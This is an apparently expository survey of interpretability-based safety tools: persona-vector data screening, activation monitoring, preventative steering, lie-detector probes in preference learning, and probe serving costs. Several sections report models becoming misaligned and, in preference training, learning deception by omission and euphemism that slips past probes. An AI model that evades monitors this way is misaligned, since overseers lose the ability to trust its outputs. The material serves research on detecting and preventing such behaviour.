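Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, use the model's activation at the last token of the prompt in place of its own response. This can work if that activation already indicates how the model will respond. A constant difference between activations at the end of a prompt and those over a full response would shift every score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Screening 10,000 examples took half an hour on one graphics processor.

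The model that processes the data can also be smaller than the one being trained. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used probes on a 1.7-billion-parameter model to select training data for a 7-billion-parameter one, with results comparable to selection by the much larger DeepSeek-V3. But those probes scored the general quality of responses, and a shift in character may depend more than quality does on which model is being trained.

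### The test on real conversations

Anthropic's researchers tried the screen on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of real conversations with language models. They scored samples by their projection difference for a trait, then fine-tuned models on high-scoring, low-scoring, or randomly selected samples. Models trained on the high-scoring samples showed more of the trait than those trained on random ones, while models trained on the low-scoring samples typically showed less.

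The researchers then used a language model to remove samples that openly displayed the trait, and repeated the comparison. The pattern remained, so projection difference had evidently detected something that the model missed.

Some of the examples the screen flagged were requests for romantic or sexual roleplay, which activated the sycophancy vector. Others were responses to underspecified questions, which encouraged hallucination. Neither is an obvious case of the trait, because a character in a romantic story isn't insincerely flattering the user, and an answer to a vague question may contain no false statement. But a model that learns to go along with whatever the user wants, or to guess what a question means instead of asking, could do the same in other conversations.

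The judge was at a disadvantage because it was asked whether a sample displayed the trait, not whether training on it would increase the trait. Projection difference also accounts for the response the model would have generated. A fairer test would show the judge both responses and ask which has more of the trait, though generating the extra response would take away part of the judge's compute savings.

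The test also compared groups of samples from the two ends of the ranking, where the effect should be largest. It shows that the ranking is informative, but not how many harmful samples a given threshold would catch or how many good ones it would discard. It also doesn't show whether the screen alone would work better than the judge alone, because the repeat test measured what the screen added after the judge had filtered the data.

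### Harmful text and harmful training data

Later experiments support the idea that a text classifier can recognise harmful text and still be a poor guide to which examples to remove. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on only bad career advice, and about 45 percent of its answers to a range of questions were then misaligned. Removing the 20 percent of the data with the highest influence scores lowered this to about 40 percent. Removing the 20 percent that WildGuard, a text classifier, rated most harmful made no significant difference.

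Another experiment used an equal mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for the influence scores, yet filtering by influence worked at least as well. Bad examples differ in how much they change a model, and a "harmful" label doesn't reflect that. The most influential examples also differed between models, and influence scores worked best on the model used to compute them. This favors screening data with the model being trained over using a single judge for all models.

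Paulo and colleagues' scores come from gradients, however, and their method needs a model that has already become misaligned. *DataShield* tests activations more directly. It aims to find ordinary training examples that make a model less likely to refuse, using projection difference with a "compliance" direction. This direction is the average activation for harmful answers to harmful requests minus the average for refusals of the same requests.

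Zhang and colleagues ranked Alpaca, a dataset of harmless instructions, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples from either end. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 12.75 percent of the harmful requests in one benchmark. Afterwards it answered:

| Ranking method | Trained on the 1,000 riskiest | Trained on the 1,000 safest |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance direction | 63.75% | 1.5% |
| Llama Guard, a text classifier | 43.75% | 18.75% |

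Training on 1,000 random examples gave 36.75 percent. The compliance direction beat Llama Guard in 17 of 18 comparisons using the riskiest examples, and in all 18 using the safest. On the same benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.5 percent after training on the Alpaca examples that the compliance direction ranked riskiest, and 44.25 percent with Llama Guard's riskiest. With the examples each method ranked safest, the scores were 0 percent for the compliance direction and 27.5 percent for Llama Guard. A classifier trained to recognise harmful text probably has little basis for ranking thousands of harmless examples.

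The riskiest examples also had much longer responses and were more often answers to open-ended questions. Ranking by length might therefore find some of the same examples with almost no computation. Filtering also doesn't remove all of the risk. Removing the riskiest fifth of 10,000 Alpaca examples reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered after fine-tuning from 61.75 to 32.5 percent, still about three times the 11 percent before any fine-tuning.

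Kowal and colleagues ran similar tests with the "evil" and "sycophancy" vectors. They mixed harmless examples with an equal number of harmful ones, removed the highest-scoring examples, and retrained Qwen2.5-7B. For the evil trait, projection difference worked better than influence functions on bad medical advice and extreme opinions. It was less reliable on wrong maths answers, where projecting the training response alone sometimes failed completely.

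Developers most need a screen for data like the wrong maths answers, because a person wouldn't suspect them of making a model evil. The simplified formula may explain the failure, because it leaves out how changes learned from one kind of text carry over to another. A model that becomes evil after training on bad arithmetic is an extreme case of this. It is also easier to predict that a whole dataset of wrong sums will cause trouble, as Anthropic did, than to find the individual wrong sums in a mixed dataset.

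On OASST1, a set of conversations written by people, the method that used the least compute did best. Fine-tuning on the full dataset raised Qwen2-7B's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5 percent of examples with the lowest projections gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Part of the reduction in the evil score may come from training on less data, and all of these evil scores are very low.

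Anthropic, Kowal and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all tested their screens by retraining models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, and projected two sets of documents containing false facts onto eight persona vectors. Only the sycophancy vector consistently distinguished the two sets, and the paper doesn't treat that difference as a clean signal of misalignment. A developer also has to choose the traits in advance, so a harmful change that matches none of them may go unnoticed. Anthropic presents the method as research on open models and doesn't claim to screen Claude's training data with it.

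### Monitoring traits in conversation

The same vectors can measure a model's character while it is in use. Anthropic's researchers combined various questions with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to strongly encouraging it. The persona vector was more active just before the model gave a response that showed the trait, so a monitor could in principle intervene before the user sees anything.

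However, the system prompts were designed to vary the trait, which makes the prediction easier. Suppose three system prompts produce average projections of 0, 5 and 10 and average trait scores of 0, 50 and 100. Within each prompt, projections and trait scores vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. The correlation across all responses is still 0.94, even though the projection cannot predict which responses under the same system prompt will be worse. Like Kumar's lie probes, such a monitor might detect the instruction rather than the behaviour.

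A vector also may not detect what its name suggests. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), the impoliteness vector separated contemptuous responses from others with an AUROC of 0.98. A sycophantic model should rarely push back against the user, but the sycophancy vector, with its sign reversed, reached an AUROC of only 0.57 at separating responses that pushed back from those that didn't.

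*The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides evidence from longer conversations, although other models played the users. It measures how close a model is to its usual assistant character by projecting the model's activations onto an axis, defined as the difference between the average activation for that character and the average for many other roles. In models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, these projections fell during discussions of therapy and of philosophical questions about AI. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a conversation in which Llama 3.3 70B drifted from the assistant character while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within a safe range along the axis reduced the problem.

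But drift isn't always dangerous. Gemma 2 27B also drifted during writing tasks, probably because users asked for a particular creative voice. A monitor based on this axis would need to distinguish such drift from the dangerous kind.

### How stable the vectors are

Developers train models in stages, so they need to know whether a vector from one stage still works at the next. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits from copies of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining, the initial training on a huge collection of text. They could extract usable vectors after 0.22 percent of pretraining, and these still changed the behaviour of the finished chat model. The evil vector reached its full effect early, while the humour vector barely worked by the end of pretraining.

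The vectors kept changing, though. The cosine similarity between the earliest vectors and those from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. That is still far above chance, since two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016.

An old vector that still works for steering may be a poor data screen. Steering can change behaviour even if the vector points only partly in the right direction, but in a ranking, the other directions mixed into the vector also affect the scores. If the training examples varied equally in every direction, the rankings from two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.3 would have a correlation of only about 0.3. Successful steering therefore isn't a good reason to reuse an old vector for screening, especially as extracting a new one takes only a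 few hundred responses.

The results were broadly similar on a second model, Apertus-8B, except that evil vectors extracted from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished chat model.

### Steering during training

A developer who wants to keep suspicious data can use Anthropic's preventative steering, which adds the unwanted persona vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) helps explain why this can work. Fine-tuning can have the same effect as adding a fixed vector to every activation. If the data would push the model 3 units toward evil and the developer adds those 3 units, the weights no longer need to change in that direction, so removing the vector leaves the model where it started. If the developer adds only 2 units, the weights learn the remaining 1.

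Anthropic reported that this limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Subtracting the vector after training also reduced the traits but made the model less capable.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on the two models Anthropic tested and the larger Qwen2.5-14B. MMLU scores again changed little, but the traits were harder to suppress. Even with the strongest steering, hallucination scores stayed at 70 percent or higher after training on data designed to cause hallucination.

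The steering had a much larger effect on refusals. On Qwen2.5-14B, the hallucination vector cut the success rate of harmful requests in one benchmark from 91.2 to 6.3 percent. Most of that drop probably reversed the effect of the fine-tuning data, which had made the models much more willing to comply. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects that varied by benchmark. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent on one benchmark and fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 percent on another. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise, but the large drops with the hallucination vector appeared in all three models.

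## Screening false facts and preference data with internal signals

*Knowingly Wrong*, a study from the research programme LASR Labs, suggests that wrong maths answers can make a model misaligned because training on them makes it state things it doesn't believe. The researchers also tested whether persona vectors could identify such data before training. Researchers at FAR.AI instead used a probe as a lie detector to influence the labels on training data, and therefore which answers earn a reward.

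### Training a model on claims it doesn't believe

The LASR researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules, sorted into five levels of wrongness. For example, placing the Eiffel Tower in Madrid is mildly wrong, and placing it afloat in the Gulf of Mexico is very wrong. After training on the mildest mathematical errors, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4 percent of the time, compared with over 60 percent after training on the worst. In all four subjects, the less the model had believed the answers before training, the more misaligned it became.

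After training, the models gave wrong answers to open-ended questions but still assigned the true answer a higher probability in multiple-choice tests. The researchers think this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

No developer would train a model on data about a floating Eiffel Tower, so the researchers next tested single facts that a developer might well change in an update. They chose 12 facts that the model already knew and made one true dataset and two false ones for each. In one example, both false datasets assert that Britain voted to stay in the European Union in 2016. For the "instructed-false" version, the researchers prompted the model to answer incorrectly on the basis of this claim and never admit that it was false. For the "immersive-false" version, they described a world where Remain had won and told the model that it knew this to be true. They then deleted the prompts,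 so the training data contain only ordinary questions and answers, some about topics such as planning a weekend in Paris.

The instructed-false data caused more misalignment for all 12 facts on one set of test questions and for 11 on another, where the remaining fact was a tie. The gap was wide for some facts and almost zero for others.

To find out what the models believed after training, the researchers compared a truthfulness probe's scores for the true and false versions of each fact. Among the instructed-false models, misalignment was higher where the true version still scored well above the false one, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on the two sets of questions. Most of the immersive-false models had come to represent the false version as true. These results fit the inconsistency explanation, but they come from 12 facts and one model, and the two kinds of answers also differ in wording.

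### What the persona vectors detected

For seven of the facts, the researchers tried to detect the problem before training. They started with two text classifiers, and added datasets of good and bad advice for comparison:

| Dataset | Flagged by Llama Guard 4 | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| False facts (highest of 14 datasets) | 2.25% | 1.25% |
| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
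| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |

Both classifiers screened for harm, and an answer about Britain's membership of the EU isn't harmful. A model asked to check facts would probably have flagged both kinds of false data.

The researchers then projected the data onto eight persona vectors, using the activations of Qwen3.6-27B before fine-tuning. Both kinds of false data scored higher than matching true data on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so unlike the text classifiers, the vectors responded to the falsehood. It was harder to tell which false dataset would do more damage:

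| Trait | Facts with a clear difference, out of 7 | Dataset with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 7 | Instructed-false |
| Dishonesty | 4 | Instructed-false |
| Manipulativeness | 3 | Instructed-false |
| Evil | 3 | Immersive-false |
| Callousness | 3 | Immersive-false |

The other three traits, overconfidence, machiavellianism and hallucination, showed little difference on average.

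The abstract's claim that persona vectors cannot tell the two framings apart is too strong given the sycophancy result. It is based on comparing each false dataset with its true counterpart, where the confidence intervals of the two framings overlapped. But overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. For example, the intervals for two independent averages of 0.5 ± 0.2 and 0.2 ± 0.2 overlap, but the difference between the averages is 0.3 ± 0.28, which excludes zero.

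Still, the sycophancy signal would make a poor filter. Instructed-false answers scored on average only 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations higher than immersive-false ones. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random instructed-false answer would outscore a random immersive-false one only about 57 to 66 percent of the time. That is enough to distinguish two large datasets, but not to pick out individual answers.

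The researchers also doubt that the signal has anything to do with misalignment. The prompt for the instructed-false data told the model to assert a claim without qualifying it, which is itself compliant behavior. The sycophancy vector may have detected that compliance. If so, it might miss equally damaging data written another way. Subtracting the true datasets should remove some of this effect, and in that comparison the two framings looked similar.

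### Faults that nobody anticipated

*Knowingly Wrong* raises a broader objection to screening data with persona vectors. Developers must choose the traits beforehand, so the screen can't flag a dataset whose fault nobody anticipated. "Evil" is an obvious trait to check for when worried about broad misalignment, but in the study, a developer who used it alone to choose between the two framings would often have kept the more damaging one.

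Adding more traits doesn't solve this, because the developer also needs to know which ones to trust. Across the 20 datasets of wrong answers, machiavellianism scores correlated with later misalignment at 0.78, and dishonesty scores at only 0.05. For the single facts, dishonesty was more useful than machiavellianism. Influence functions also require choosing a trait, since Kowal and colleagues had to specify evil or sycophancy before they could rank training examples.

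A screen could instead measure how strongly the model disbelieves the training answers, which doesn't require naming a trait. This might work for the wrong maths answers. But the instructed-false and immersive-false datasets assert the same claim, so the model disbelieves it equally before training on either. To distinguish them, a screen would have to predict whether training will change that belief, which the researchers could measure only after training.

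A developer could also measure the whole difference between the activations for a training response and for the model's own response, instead of projecting it onto chosen directions. But a large difference could be harmless, since data in a new language or format would also produce one. The developer would need records of many earlier training runs to learn which differences lead to problems.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, collected such records but made predictions from text rather than activations. They fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. In their system, a language model searches a dataset and reports any corrupting patterns, without being told what behaviour to look for. Another step scores how strongly those patterns promote each of the 16 behaviours, and the highest score is used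 to estimate how broadly the data will corrupt a model. This estimate correlated at 0.79 with the number of behaviours that got worse.

On unfamiliar datasets and the five most capable models, the full system predicted which behaviours would get worse with an AUROC of 0.801, compared with 0.653 for the best language model that made the prediction directly. The language model that writes the report samples only 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples, so it can cost less than a judge that processes every example. But the scores still depend on a list of 16 behaviours. When Chen and colleagues removed flagged examples from a real dataset, the models trained on the rest did better on the multiple-choice questions but showed little advantage in open-ended conversations.

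A screen that learns from past runs also needs good measurements of how they went wrong, not only how often. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that models with the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in different ways. Emergent misalignment also depends on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, whereas the LASR researchers produced plenty of it in a model with 27 billion. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the problem and kept over 90 percent of the performance on the intended task. Testing a model repeatedly during training can therefore catch some faults that a data screen misses, provided the tests are broad enough.

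### How a lie detector can influence rewards

In preference learning, a labeller compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices, then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If labellers believe plausible but false responses and prefer them, this process trains the language model to lie.

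*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied a possible remedy called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). The developer pays for reliable honesty labels on a small share of the responses, trains a linear probe on them, and runs the probe on the remaining responses. Flagged responses go to expensive labellers who can recognise lies, and the rest go to cheap labellers who can't.

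The experiments use simulated labellers. A lie that the probe misses is worth 2 points, a truthful response 1 point, and a lie that the probe flags −1. The chance that the labeller prefers the truthful response is

$$P(\text{truth preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}{e^{R_{\text{truth}}} + e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}$$

A lie that the probe misses beats the truthful response 73 percent of the time, while a lie that it flags does so 12 percent of the time. Truthful responses therefore win most comparisons overall if the probe's recall is above about 38 percent, though missed lies still win most of theirs whatever the recall.

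What the model learns depends partly on how far training lets it move from its starting behaviour. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed. If training fully optimises this objective, the probability of each response $y$ becomes

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

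Suppose a model starts out telling the truth 80 percent of the time and the probe detects 90 percent of its lies. If the reward model has learned the three rewards perfectly, the result is:

| Type of response | Before training | Strong penalty ($\beta = 1$) | Weak penalty ($\beta = 0.25$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 80% | 91% | 42% |
| Lie that the probe detects | 18% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| Lie that the probe misses | 2% | 6% | 58% |

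With the strong penalty, the model lies less than half as often as before, but three times as many lies go undetected. With the weak penalty, it lies most of the time and the probe detects almost none of the lies, so a developer who tracked only the probe's alarms would think this model was the more honest of the two.

### Honesty at high recall and evasion at low recall

Cundy and Gleave observed both outcomes, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B. When the model learned from rewards on its own new responses, it lied more than 85 percent of the time in some runs, but became honest when recall was high enough or the penalty was strong enough. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from the fixed pairs without generating new responses, kept the lying rate below 25 percent at realistic recall levels. But Llama-3.1-8B initially lied about 22 percent of the time, so a rate just under 25 percent wouldn't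 be an improvement.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* extended the experiment to Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. The models answer questions about information in their prompts, some of it embarrassing, and GPT-4o judges whether each answer is deceptive. At 99 percent recall, undetected deception fell from 34 percent of answers for the smallest Llama to 14 percent for the largest.

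When the probe had low recall, training made the models more deceptive. With a probe that caught 70 percent of lies, the share of deceptive answers from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 30 to 74 percent. Many of these answers mislead by omission. In one example, a museum's curator asks whether the collection is ready for a gala. The model has information that a prized Ming vase is probably counterfeit, but its answer discusses a new exhibit and a Chippendale desk instead.

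Recall matters so much because each lie the probe misses becomes an example that trains the reward model to score lies above the truth. Among about 55,000 pairs of responses, a probe with 60 percent recall leaves around 22,000 such examples, while one with 99 percent recall leaves about 550.

The improvement with size is less impressive than it seems, because larger models were more honest before training. The smallest models initially gave deceptive answers about 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for the largest. The smallest Llama may therefore have improved far more than the largest. At recall levels up to 80 percent, larger reward models were also better at recognising the lies that the cheap labellers prefer, which increases the pressure to deceive. The FAR.AI researchers found that the larger models' initial honesty compensated for this. They had only one training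 run for the largest Llama, but the trend at high recall holds without it.

The study also uses "undetected" loosely, since it counts a lie as detected only if the probe's score exceeds 0.999. In one answer, the smallest Llama denied any concerns about fraudulent insurance claims and scored 0.967, which a lower threshold would have flagged. The 34 and 14 percent figures are therefore closer to overall rates of lying than to rates of evading the probe.

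The probe needs training data similar to the responses it will check. A probe trained on a different dataset kept deception about as low, but on Qwen models it flagged more than 30 percent of truthful responses at 90 percent recall. On Llama-3.1-8B, it flagged roughly half of truthful responses at 99 percent recall. Since every pair contains one lie, about three quarters of all responses would go to the expensive labellers at that rate.

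Another variant gives every flagged response a negative reward, so nobody has to review it. This worked about as well as the standard method at high recall, even when the probe flagged half the truthful responses. If the probe flags both responses in a pair, the choice between them is random, which adds noise but doesn't favor lying.

### Instructed and uninstructed lies

These results depend on the probe catching the lies that actually occur. To test this on the models' own writing, the FAR.AI researchers collected truthful and deceptive responses from two Llama models. Most of the deceptive responses came after the researchers told the models to deceive, but some came without that instruction.

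| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on all lies | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Uninstructed lies in the test | 271 of 2,979 | 122 of 2,928 |
| Uninstructed lies flagged | 9% | 2% |

The AUROC is high despite this failure because uninstructed lies are rare in the test. A probe that ranked instructed lies perfectly and uninstructed lies at random would still score about 0.95 on the smaller model's responses and 0.98 on the larger one's.

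The researchers also compared each lie with a truthful answer to the same prompt. A probe trained on the model's own responses scored the uninstructed lie higher in 61 percent of cases for the smaller model and 72 percent for the larger. A probe trained on other models' responses did so in 54 and 53 percent of cases, barely better than guessing. Instructed lies scored higher than the truthful answers in at least 90 percent of cases.

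The FAR.AI researchers don't consider this strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the lies it missed are subtle. Their examples partly support this. In one, a religious leader asks about the safety of donation shipments, and the supposedly deceptive answer states that explosive devices got through undetected. The truthful answer says the same in almost identical words, so it is hard to count the probe's nearly equal scores for the two as a failure.

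But this example looks more like a labelling error than a subtle lie. Labelling errors can't explain the whole result, though. If the probe caught 90 percent of genuine lies and flagged no truthful answers, about 98 percent of the larger model's uninstructed "lies" would have to be mislabelled for it to flag only 2 percent of them. The researchers' other examples include real euphemisms, such as calling the suppression of news outlets "adjustments".

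Instructed lies may also be unusually easy to recognise. Several examples are theatrical, with stage directions such as a nervous smile or a hushed tone. The models received the instruction to deceive only while writing, so the probe may have learned this style rather than the instruction itself. Kumar's probes, by contrast, appeared to detect the instruction. A fairer test of the researchers' reply would compare instructed and uninstructed lies that are equally subtle.

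Even if the reply is right, subtle lies matter most for this method, because cheap labellers notice blatant lies more easily and the models that learned to deceive did so largely through omission and euphemism. If the probe caught only 2 to 9 percent of the lies in a preference dataset, the simulated labellers' rules would favour the lie in 68 to 72 percent of comparisons, and training would reward dishonesty despite the probe.

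### Discarding data and rewarding answers

A persona-vector screen is applied before training starts, so the model can't adapt to it. If the vector misses a tenth of the harmful examples, that fraction doesn't change during training. When a detector influences rewards, however, training makes the responses the detector misses more common, and its recall on the model's new responses can fall even if the detector never changes.

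SOLiD limits this pressure in two ways. The probe labels the data once and isn't used again during training, so the model can exploit only weaknesses that the reward model has learned. The probe also reads activations from the original model, which stays fixed, so the trained model can change its wording but can't hide a lie by changing its own activations. Retraining the probe on the trained models' activations left the rate of undetected deception about the same. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* cites earlier work in which models learned to evade monitors that were used directly in training.

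Discarding flagged data isn't always safer, however. Every pair in FAR.AI's preference data contains a lie, so removing the pairs with flagged lies would leave only pairs with missed lies. The cheap labellers prefer those missed lies 73 percent of the time. Discarding works better when most of the data is sound, or when someone can correct the remaining labels.

A developer who uses a lie detector to reward answers needs a separate way to count lies, because the detector may flag fewer answers either when the model lies less or when it gets better at evading detection. Both FAR.AI studies used GPT-4o to count lies. In the later study, it agreed with a human on 86 percent of 50 responses. GPT-4o might also have worked as the detector, since the prompt contains the facts needed to recognise each lie. Checking 55,000 pairs of responses this way would take about 110,000 calls, while a probe needs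 one pass of the original model over each response. The later study didn't test any text classifiers as detectors, so it doesn't show whether a probe is less accurate than one.

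## The cost of training and serving many probes

Probes add very few operations per token, but estimates based on that count leave out the labelled examples needed for training, the memory that probes take up, the software that gets activations out of a running model, and the work of rechecking probes whenever the model changes. This overhead matters more to a developer who wants hundreds of probes, say one for each kind of harm. The probes can share some of it, but each needs its own labels.

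### Probes built from logic gates

Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, designed probes small enough to run by the thousand and measured their overhead in real serving software. Each probe uses the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An ordinary SAE probe takes a weighted sum of these features, while GateWatch converts each feature to true-or-false values. A feature "fires" at a token if its activity exceeds a fixed threshold. For each text, GateWatch records whether the feature fires at the last token, whether it fires anywhere, and whether it fires at least twice.

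Gemma-2-9B, the model in the study, has 42 layers with about 16,000 SAE features each, which gives roughly two million true-or-false values. GateWatch ranks these values by the difference in how often they are true in the two classes. For example, a value that is true for 70 percent of spam and 10 percent of other emails scores 0.6. GateWatch then keeps the top few values and looks for a short rule that combines them with AND, OR, NOT, and XOR gates. An XOR gate is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Of three methods for finding rules, a search through many possible formulas worked best on average.

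A simplified spam rule, adapted from the study's illustration, uses one feature for special offers and one for personal names. It flags a text if the offer feature fires anywhere and the name feature doesn't fire at the last token:

| Offer anywhere | Name at the last token | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

"Get your free prize" matches the third row, and "Thanks, John" matches the second. The serving software stores only the table's last column. A rule with five two-input gates has at most six inputs, so its table has at most 64 rows and the last column fits in a single 64-bit number.

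GateWatch's rules averaged 80.49 percent accuracy on 24 tasks, including spam, toxicity and grammar, using 3.8 features and 3.5 gates on average. Probes that use all 16,000 SAE features of one layer scored 1.17 percentage points higher, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But GateWatch could choose features from every layer and token, while the probes used only features from the last token at layer 20. When limited to that token and layer, GateWatch scored 74.02 percent, 7.64 points below the probes.

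An ordinary linear probe scored higher than either, reaching 83.76 percent from the last token at layer 20. Spanioli and David list it as four times the size of a GateWatch probe, at 112.6 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes) against 26.3. But in their serving test, 1,000 linear probes took up 6.8 MiB, or about 7 KiB each. The linear probe is therefore both smaller and more accurate, and the gates' main advantage is that people can read their rule. Reading it depends on machine-written descriptions of the features, which are sometimes vague or wrong.

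### Serving 1,000 probes at once

Serving software handles many requests together and keeps a KV cache for each one, which stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The software doesn't normally keep activations once the next layer has used them, so operators have to modify it before any probe can run. Probes also take up memory that the KV cache could use, which leaves less room for simultaneous requests.

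Spanioli and David modified vLLM, an open-source serving program, and ran it on one graphics processor. Storing the activations of all 42 layers until the end of each step reduced throughput (the number of tokens generated per second) by 7.2 percent before any probes ran. They avoided this by updating every probe's total as each layer finished, then discarding that layer's activations.

For linear probes that average over tokens, keeping a running total of each probe's score gives the same answer as keeping a running average of the activations, and takes much less memory. The average needs 42 × 3,584 numbers per request, or 588 KiB. The totals for 1,000 probes need only 1,000 numbers, or 3.9 KiB.

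| 1,000 probes | Memory for weights | Extra memory per request | Throughput kept | KV cache kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 20, last token** | | | | |
| Linear, running totals | 6.8 MiB | none | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| GateWatch | 26 MiB | none | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| **All layers and tokens** | | | | |
| Linear, stored activations | 287 MiB | 588 KiB | 85.1% | 76.5% |
| Linear, running totals | 287 MiB | 3.9 KiB | 95.8% | 99.3% |
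| Small neural networks | 4,594 MiB | 588 KiB | 81.3% | 68.5% |
| SAE probes, selected features | 1,541 MiB | 439 KiB | 66.1% | 72.2% |
| GateWatch | 27 MiB | 0.98 KiB | 97.1% | 99.8% |

GateWatch kept 97 to 98 percent of normal throughput in every setting. But the software matters as much as the type of probe. The same linear probe weights reduced throughput by 15 percent when the software stored activations and by 4 percent when it kept running totals.

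Counting operations per token underestimates how much probes slow a model down. By McKenzie and colleagues' method, 1,000 linear probes at one layer need about 7 million operations per token, or 0.04 percent of what Gemma-2-9B needs. The measured loss of throughput was between 0.1 and 1.9 percent, depending on software design and the kind of traffic. That loss is still small for 1,000 probes, but it ranges from about 2.5 to nearly 50 times the estimate.

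Only 48 of the 1,000 GateWatch probes were real. The rest were synthetic copies with different features, and the competing probes had random weights at every layer except layer 20. This setup is fine for measuring resource use, which doesn't depend on whether the probes' answers are right, but it provides no evidence that anyone can build 1,000 useful probes.

### What 80 percent accuracy would mean for rare harms

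Suppose a probe correctly classifies 80 percent of harmful texts and 80 percent of harmless ones. If 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, it catches 80 of them and raises about 200,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 2,500 is correct. Its overall accuracy is 80 percent, while a probe that never flagged anything would be 99.99 percent accurate on the same traffic. As the first stage of a cascade, it would send about a fifth of all traffic to the next stage, compared with 5.5 percent for Anthropic's probe.

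On one of the 24 tasks, recognising AI-generated text, GateWatch scored 98.84 percent. But 98.8 percent of the test texts belong to one class, so always choosing that class would score about as well.

Running many probes increases false alarms, as does checking many steps of an agent's run. If each probe has a 1 percent false positive rate, 48 independent probes would together flag 38 percent of harmless texts, and 1,000 would flag nearly all of them. To keep the combined rate at 1 percent, each of the 1,000 would need a false positive rate of about 0.001 percent, far below what these accuracy tests could measure. An operator can reduce a linear probe's false alarms by raising its threshold, but a logic circuit outputs only true or false, so the developer would have to build a new rule.

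### Training with a handful of harmful examples

Spanioli and David used 1,024 labelled examples for most tasks, split evenly between the two classes. At that rate, 1,000 probes would need about a million labels, and for a rare harm there may not be 500 real examples to label.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes with only 1 to 10 positive examples. The two tasks were recognising spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B and recognising dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it says when asked neutrally.

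The researchers compared two ways of using the few positives they had. Balanced training pairs them with an equal number of negatives, so three spam emails go with three ordinary ones. Imbalanced training uses all the negatives available, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty, and gives the rare class more weight. For the five best probe designs, using all the negatives had these average effects:

| Test | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives |
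|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

The extra negatives helped most when positives were scarcest. They didn't clearly help when probes trained on emails were used to detect spam in text messages, where recall fell. A developer with three examples of a new harm faces a similar problem, because the next case may look quite different from those three.

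Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse on average, probably because the probes began to learn GPT-4o mini's style. Some of the synthetic emails were nearly identical.

"Reliable" in the title is too strong a word for an alarm on rare harms. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and a developer with three positive examples couldn't know in advance which five designs would do best. The study also doesn't include a text classifier as a baseline. For the spam test, the researchers kept only emails that Gemma classified correctly when asked, so a prompted Gemma would have scored perfectly.

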